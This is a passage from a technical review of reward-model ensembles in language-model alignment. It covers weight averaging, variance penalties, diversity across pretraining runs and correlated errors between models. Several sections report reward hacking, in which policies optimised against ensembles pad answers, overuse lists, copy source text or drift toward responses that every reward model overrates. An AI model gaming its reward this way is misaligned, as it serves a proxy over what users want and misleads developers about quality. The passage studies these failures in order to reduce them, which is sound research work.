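Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network. It works for these fine-tuned models because their shared pretraining keeps their weights close enough together, so the method needs ensemble members that aren't too different.

On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the merged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by a larger language model. Merging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimisation but didn't raise the peak reward. WARM also beat an ordinary ensemble that averaged scores, but Ramé and colleagues tested that ensemble with only two members because of the computation it requires.

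They explain the benefit of averaging weights with a simplified network in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the members' scores makes the feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². For a feature that only 10% of runs learn, such as a memorised labelling mistake, averaging weights reduces that factor from 0.1 to 0.01. This fits an experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, in which the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble that averaged scores.

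By the same calculation, merging works against diversifying hypotheses. If every run learns to reward length and only one in five learns to check correctness, length keeps its full weight and the weight on correctness falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The merged model also returns a single score, so a developer who wants to know whether its members disagreed has to keep the original models and run them separately, at least on a sample of responses.

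*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges parts of one reward model instead of combining several. It copies the model's feed-forward layers into eight "experts", trains them on preference data and averages them back into an ordinary model. With a TinyLlama model of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that used four or six experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. Their gold scores still fell after peaking. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it may have missed some of their shared biases.

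### Moving less where the members disagree

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* keeps the members' mean reward r̄ and changes the penalty for leaving the starting policy. With σ² as the variance of the members' scores for response y, the policy maximises the average of

r̄(y) − σ²(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Making a response ten times as likely adds a penalty term of 2.3 if the variance of its reward across the ensemble is 1, and 9.2 if the variance is 4. The policy therefore tends to keep responses that the reward models score very differently near their original probability. An ordinary variance penalty can make these responses rarer than they were at the start, even if there was good reason for the starting policy to produce them often.

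The paper illustrates this with three possible responses, the worst of which has the least certain reward. In 1,000 simulations, a policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware policy. The researchers also trained 80 language-model policies with each method for every pairing of policy and reward source they tested, such as GPT-2 with the ensemble of ten Gemma reward models. The true rewards of the variance-aware policies consistently varied less from run to run.

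The paper proves that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the policy it started from. The proof assumes that the reward errors average zero and are independent across responses, so it doesn't cover reward models that consistently prefer padding. This matters for response E because all five members give it the same score, so its variance is zero and the policy isn't penalised for moving towards it.

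The penalty also uses the variance of each response's score. For the ten Gemma models, this variance came mostly from shifts common to both responses in a pair, so the penalty may depend more on the prompt than on differences in how the models rank the responses.

### Starting from a more conservative policy

Another form of caution is to keep the policy close to a trusted model before optimising it against the ensemble. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that this can backfire. They trained a Qwen3-14B policy with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. This method has its own β, which they set to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Higher values keep the policy closer to the original model.

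Sahoo and colleagues then trained each of the three policies further on the mean score of three Qwen3-1.7B reward models. Each reward model was trained on its own random resample of UltraFeedback, and the true reward was accuracy on school mathematics problems. To measure how far the ensemble's score outgrew accuracy, they divided each by its starting value, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and added up the positive gaps over the run.

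| β in the first stage | Damage | Mean disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rose with conservatism, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only three settings, without error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six by chance. The penalty for moving during the second stage also depended on β, so conservatism was not the only thing that changed between settings.

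The damage measure looks unreliable. The gap was mostly negative, and in the least conservative run it fell to about −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the calculation probably divided by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. In that case, any correct answer would produce a huge negative gap and hide whatever damage had occurred.

The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a higher β makes the policy's output less varied and so easier to push towards the reward models' errors. But the three policies' outputs were almost equally random at the start of the second stage, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that randomness rises with β. The experiment also used only the mean, so it doesn't test whether a pessimistic rule such as the minimum backfires.

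### Avoiding a dispute or settling it

In the earlier example, a user wants a review of a weak business plan. Three of the five reward models score a frank review 5 and a flattering one 0, and the other two do the reverse. All five give a vague review 2. The frank review has the highest mean score, 3. Under either the minimum or the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the frank review scores 0 and the vague one scores highest, with 2.

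The vague review is a reasonable choice if nobody is available to say what users want, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the preference data. If people label the pair and consistently prefer frankness, the developer can give more weight to the three members whose scores match those labels, which raises the frank review's mean score towards 5.

A variance penalty can also hide disagreements between reward models that people ought to see. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Low disagreement at the end of a penalised run may just mean that the policy has stopped writing responses on which the members disagree. To find pairs worth labelling, a developer could sample from the starting policy, or from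 a copy trained without the penalty.

If users want different things, labels won't resolve a disagreement between reward models. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand et al., 2026) trains a policy to cover several possible reward functions. The policy writes a set of responses to each prompt. Each reward function gives the set the score of its highest-scoring response, and the policy is trained to maximise the average of these scores across the reward functions.

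Suppose one reward function gives 1 to frank reviews and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for flattering reviews. The policy writes two reviews at a time, and only the higher score from each reward function counts. If the policy is always frank, its average across the two reward functions is 0.5. If it picks one of the two styles at random for each review, there is a 75% chance that at least one review is in the style a given reward function rewards, so the average is 0.75. A vague review scores 0 on both. The policy therefore learns to offer both styles, and a user who sees both can choose. The ensemble still has to include a reward function that matches what users want, and if all the reward functions overrate padding, both reviews will be padded.

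## Whether shared pretraining limits how different the hypotheses can be

An ensemble can reveal an ambiguity only if its members learn rules that resolve it differently. In low-compute ensembles, every member starts from the same pretrained model, and that model may limit which rules any of them can learn.

### The argument from shared features

The argument has four steps:

1. The members compute their rewards from the same features, or from slightly altered copies of them.
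2. If those features don't carry a rule, or carry it only weakly, no member learns it.
3. The intended concept and a proxy may give different answers because of exactly such a rule.
4. The members can therefore agree where the training data leaves the answer open, so agreement is weak evidence that the data settles it.

In the earlier example, the pretrained model's features don't depend on whether a cited source exists. If answers with real sources beat answers with none in the preference data, and no answer cites an invented source, then a hundred heads would all reward invented sources as highly as real ones. Because the heads would agree, the developer would see no sign of a problem.

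The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the features are to carry both rules. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the data leaves some important question open. If it does and the features carry both rules, the members visibly disagree 80% of the time. Otherwise they always agree.

| Chance that the features carry both rules | Chance that an open question shows up as disagreement | Probability of an open question after the members agree |
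|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 38% |
| 10% | 8% | 48% |

In the bottom row, agreement has barely changed the developer's estimate. HyRe's null results on four WILDS datasets are ambiguous for the same reason.

### Missing features and neglected features

Large pretrained models compute many features, including some that their own predictions barely use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) demonstrates this with a method called deep feature reweighting. The method trains a network on data with a shortcut, such as birds that usually appear on matching backgrounds, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut fails. The retrained network matches or beats much more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. The networks had learned the intended features even when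 the shortcut was much simpler than those features, and in some cases even when the training data contained no counterexamples.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses the same procedure to measure how accurately a linear classifier can recover the intended feature from a network. The paper finds that Group DRO, which concentrates on the combination with the highest loss, gets most of its advantage from a better-weighted last layer. Its features are not much better than those from ordinary training.

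These results are a serious objection to the argument's second step. If the features already encode the intended concept, a head on the frozen model can learn it, and the remaining problem is to make at least one head do so.

Retraining the last layer still requires suitable data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the last layers of image networks and of BERT on held-out data with different proportions of each combination of label and shortcut. Retraining brought no improvement when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, but it sharply raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination when the held-out data was better balanced. For reward models, the equivalent would be comparisons in which quality and length conflict, or a diversity loss on target pairs that contain such conflicts.

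The benchmarks also test concepts that pretraining probably covered. The bird experiments start from a network trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many bird species. The success of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a language model's features distinguish a real source from an invented one.

Even when a feature exists, every head may neglect it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why this happens in linear classifiers. Training favours small weights, either because of an explicit penalty or because of how gradient descent behaves when the classes are separable. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to change the score. If direction k in feature space has variance λ_k and contributes v_k² to the variance of the scores, the penalty is proportional to

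Σ v_k² / λ_k

If the length direction has 25 times the variance of the correctness direction, relying on correctness incurs 25 times the penalty of relying on length to the same degree. This applies to every head on those features, whatever its seed.

*Whitening* removes the imbalance by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance. Holstege and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples, in which a proxy matched the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the intended feature. An ordinary classifier used the proxy for most examples and fitted the exceptions with irrelevant noise features. On test data where the proxy was uninformative, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and was still far better than ordinary training when there were more. It also improved robustness on standard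 benchmarks, and it does not require the proxy to be identified.

Whitening can't help with a perfect proxy, though. In the earlier two-feature example, every training difference was a multiple of (1, 1), so the data varied in only one direction. Rescaling that direction leaves the head's preferences unchanged. The developer would need target data or new labels to separate the two rules.

Adapters can build features that the frozen model lacks, so members with adapters may not share all their features. But fine-tuning can also make features worse. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Otherwise, a classifier on the fine-tuned features does worse than one on the original pretrained features. Whether preference data meets this condition depends partly on how consistently annotators reward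 quality.

Fine-tuning may also stop too soon. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easier spurious feature slows learning of the intended one, and that the delay can be substantial even when the spurious feature is only slightly simpler. Every member of an adapter ensemble would face the same delay, so a short training run could end before any of them learned the intended feature. This might be one reason the members of plain adapter ensembles often seem alike.

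A developer who suspects that a particular feature is missing can test for it by training a small classifier on the frozen features. In the citation example, the training data would be a few hundred responses labelled by whether their sources exist. If the classifier does no better than chance on new responses, adding similar heads is unlikely to help. If it does well, the features encode the distinction, and a diversity loss or better-chosen comparisons may get a head to use it. But this test works only for properties the developer has already thought of.

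### Five pretraining runs and 25 reward models

Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text each model trained on, since no run got through the whole corpus.

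They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one over summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the other over replies from a digital assistant. In the third, the models predicted whether a summary was consistent with its source. A *finetune ensemble* combined five reward models from one pretraining run, and a *pretrain ensemble* combined five from five different pretraining runs.

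The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16. If they chose at random, they would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining run | Different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 58% | 41% |
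| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, by 11 to 26 percentage points. This difference was smallest for the largest models on both tasks, mostly because larger models from the same run agreed less with each other. Fine-tuning seeds therefore seem to produce more variety in larger models, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

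A finetune ensemble can also miss much of an overestimate. On TL;DR, the summaries that a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest out of 64 got an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from reward models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from other runs. If the models from other runs are closer to the truth, the models from the same run reveal just under half of the overestimate. At the two smaller model sizes, they reveal only a little over a quarter.

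Pretrain ensembles also selected better responses, as judged by a larger T5 reward model that compared each selected response with one from the starting policy. With the largest reward models and 64 summaries to choose from, the selected summary won 90.0% of comparisons when a pretrain ensemble chose it, 87.3% when a finetune ensemble did and 85.3% when a single model did. With 32 assistant replies to choose from, the rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. For the replies, most of the gain over a single model came from using several fine-tuning seeds, and separate pretraining added only about one percentage point.

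The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share some of their errors. PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on that data, also rated the pretrain ensembles' summaries higher, but its ratings of assistant replies did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble.

In reinforcement learning, the difference could be much larger. With the smallest reward models on assistant replies, halving the KL penalty lowered the first judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for finetune ensembles, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for pretrain ensembles. On the factual-consistency task, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models there rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

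Pretrain ensembles still did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble of 770-million-parameter models, roughly 50% of the policy's replies were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post. The policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual ensemble members mostly changed in the same ways.

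Shared weights can't explain these errors, because every member had its own pretraining run. But the members shared an architecture and were trained on the same kind of web text and the same preference data. In that data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation greatly amplified both. The data has no similar tendency towards lists, so the cause of that error is less clear. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the training data, to responses on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

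### Using a different base model

Pretrained models from different companies differ in far more than their random seeds. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and recorded its reward for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. They then used word lists from psychology to compare how the models scored two kinds of values, *agency* (individual goals such as success) and *communion* (relationships such as friendship).

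Across 27 positive wordings of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The ten top-scoring answers contained an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before reward training.

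Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical preference data, using rank-32 adapters on small Llama and Gemma models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed at first, then held steady from about a third of the way through training. With subsets of another dataset, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset mattered little. Training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Qwen models and either Llama or Gemma.

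An ensemble that mixed Llama and Gemma would reveal this difference, which one built only on Llama could hide. The result also shows that adapters don't automatically remove a base model's influence. But one-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models usually score. The runs also used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the rankings would have changed with a different seed alone.

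The choice of base model matters even when training includes a diversity loss. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT on image networks with different architectures and pretraining methods, keeping the training data the same. One task used the bird photographs with a perfect proxy. The other used 65 object categories, with product pictures and clip art for training and ordinary photographs for testing. Replacing the best network with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both tasks, and the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy did poorly on both.

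The best target data also depends on the network. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues built training data that fitted three rules: the true labeling, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn, and one that a convolutional network tends to learn. They then trained both networks with D-BAT on two sets of target images.

| True labels in the target data always contradict | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
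|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's usual rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The convolutional network's usual rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each network did well only when the target data contradicted the rule it would otherwise have learned first. A developer who changes the base model may therefore also need new target data. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis its own architecture and pretraining method. All of these tests used images, and language models may be less sensitive to the choice of architecture and pretraining method.

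### How much another similar member adds

By the formula given earlier, the average error of n members has variance σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ], where σ² is each member's error variance and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. The average of m independent members would have variance σ²/m, so the correlated ensemble is worth

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent members. This number can never exceed 1/ρ.

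| Correlation ρ | Worth of 5 members | Worth of 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Five ensemble members with a correlation of 0.3 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.8, which are worth about 1.25 independent members.

Shared errors don't show up as disagreement, so the expected variance between members is only (1 − ρ)σ², which is 0.2σ² when the correlation ρ is 0.8. A developer who assumed that five such members were independent would divide 0.2σ² by five and estimate the error variance of their average as 0.04σ². The true error variance is 0.84σ², 21 times as large.

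These formulas describe errors that vary around zero, but the errors may also have a common bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse this case for reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, with r̄ as the average reward over that distribution. They prove that as the ensemble grows, the true quality achieved by optimising against its mean score approaches the quality achieved by optimising against r̄. The expected gap shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so quadrupling the ensemble roughly halves the gap.

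If r̄ is the true reward, a large enough ensemble leads to the ideal policy. But if the members score padding 1 point too high on average, so does r̄, and adding members brings the policy closer to one that pads its answers.

Which errors remain in r̄ depends on what the developer varies between runs. If the runs differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, r̄ keeps the errors caused by their shared pretrained model. Repeating the pretraining with different seeds averages out errors that depend on the pretraining seed, but not errors caused by the corpus or the preference data. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' observation that pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles but still rewarded lists.

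The theorem doesn't specify how many ensemble members are enough. The bound behind it contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If M is 1 and β is 0.2, the constant can reach about 110,000. This is a worst case, and the paper's experiments don't include ensembles.

### Errors shared by separately trained language models

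Building each member on a different company's model should lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using existing results for 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on HuggingFace's.

| Leaderboard | Questions | Agreement when both models err | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
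|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm accuracy had a stronger influence. In a regression, a pair's agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and 13.5 points higher if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing the best available models therefore tends to make errors more correlated.

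Random guessing is a weak baseline for these comparisons because some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others. Mistakes in the answer key also make two correct models appear to share an error.

In a third test, closer to reward modelling, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. If their true errors were this correlated, any number of such models would be worth at most 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, because an odd human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

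A later study examined models' features as well as their answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 open-weight models, which came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. For each model, they trained linear probes on its internal features to separate true claims from false ones. These probes resemble linear reward heads, except that each sits on a separately pretrained model.

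The study measures *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two hypotheses are each wrong on 20% of inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of inputs. An error correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Lower correlation therefore reduces shared errors, but a less accurate second hypothesis can easily cancel the benefit.

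In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 for another. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. These weak results were partly due to two families that contributed only one model each, because those models were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the second type was 8.4% both within and across families, so the rise disappeared but the effect remained weak.

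Gorbett and colleagues also checked whether the probes made similar errors because they had trained on the same examples. Training the two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for one type and didn't lower it for the other, and false agreement stayed the same. Both halves came from the same datasets, so this doesn't rule out errors caused by how those datasets were built.

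Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, and the models' ordinary writing helps predict which pairs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately. The saving is larger when the responses have more structure in common. They then subtracted the part of the saving they could predict from the responses' length and mix of characters.

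Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested. The average correlation was −0.22, after controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. With two stronger measures of meaning, it weakened to −0.13 and −0.11. Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose diverse groups of five models, which needed no labelled answers. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gains are small partly because current models differ so little.

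Simpler measures of diversity can be misleading. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026), who was not involved in the 2025 study, examined groups of three models on three benchmarks. One simple measure is the share of questions that two models don't both answer correctly. Its rank correlation with the models' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a developer who maximised it would mostly pick weak models.

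A majority vote beat the best model in the group in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of groups on the three benchmarks. Yet in every group, another model correctly answered a question that the best model got wrong. Voting failed to exploit most of these differences. Hypothesis diversification has a better chance of exploiting them when a person can label disputed inputs, because the labels can show that a minority is correct.

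### From question answering to reward models

Models can make similar errors because they share pretrained weights, pretraining text or the data for the final task. The studies vary these in different combinations.

| Comparison | Pretrained weights | Pretraining data | Data for the final task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues, finetune ensembles | Same | Same | Same |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, pretrain ensembles | Different | Different samples of one corpus | Same |
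| Christian and colleagues, controlled runs | Different | Different companies' data | Same within each comparison |
| Benoit and colleagues | Different | Images, with varied pretraining methods | Same |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly different | Unknown overlap | No common training set |
| Gorbett and colleagues, probes | Different | Unknown overlap | Same, then separate halves |

The T5 experiment shows that sharing a pretraining run makes reward models more alike. It is the only experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of shared weights on reward models, but the text samples changed along with the weights. Comparisons between companies' models show that errors are still correlated when the weights are separate, but they can't show how much of that correlation comes from overlapping text, because the overlap is unknown.

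The 60% figure from Helm has no direct equivalent for reward models. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a comparison between two responses has only one wrong answer, so two reward models that both get it wrong always agree. The correlation between their errors is the more useful measure.

Suppose two reward models each get 30% of comparisons wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of comparisons, and 16% of the preferences they agreed on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.36, taken from the probes, both would be wrong on 17% of comparisons, and 23% of their agreed preferences would be wrong. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that 23% only to 21%.

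The real correlation for reward models could be higher, because members of a reward ensemble usually train on the same preference data, which is another source of shared error. It could also be lower, because reward models may make different kinds of mistakes. Many mistakes in question answering come from missing knowledge or tempting wrong options, while a reward model may err by favouring a style. Two companies' models could lack the same fact and still differ on whether they favour lists.

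One label-free check for shared errors doesn't carry over well to reward models. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. A reward model that compares the two claims normally ranks one above the other, so it can't accept both. If every member ranked the false claim higher, the check would miss the shared error.

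Question-answering benchmarks also use fixed questions, while a policy in training keeps moving towards responses that score well. Two reward models could have nearly independent errors on ordinary responses and still both overrate an unusual response that the policy learns to produce. To measure that risk, a developer would have to compare reward models on an optimised policy's responses, including some reward models that weren't used to train that policy.
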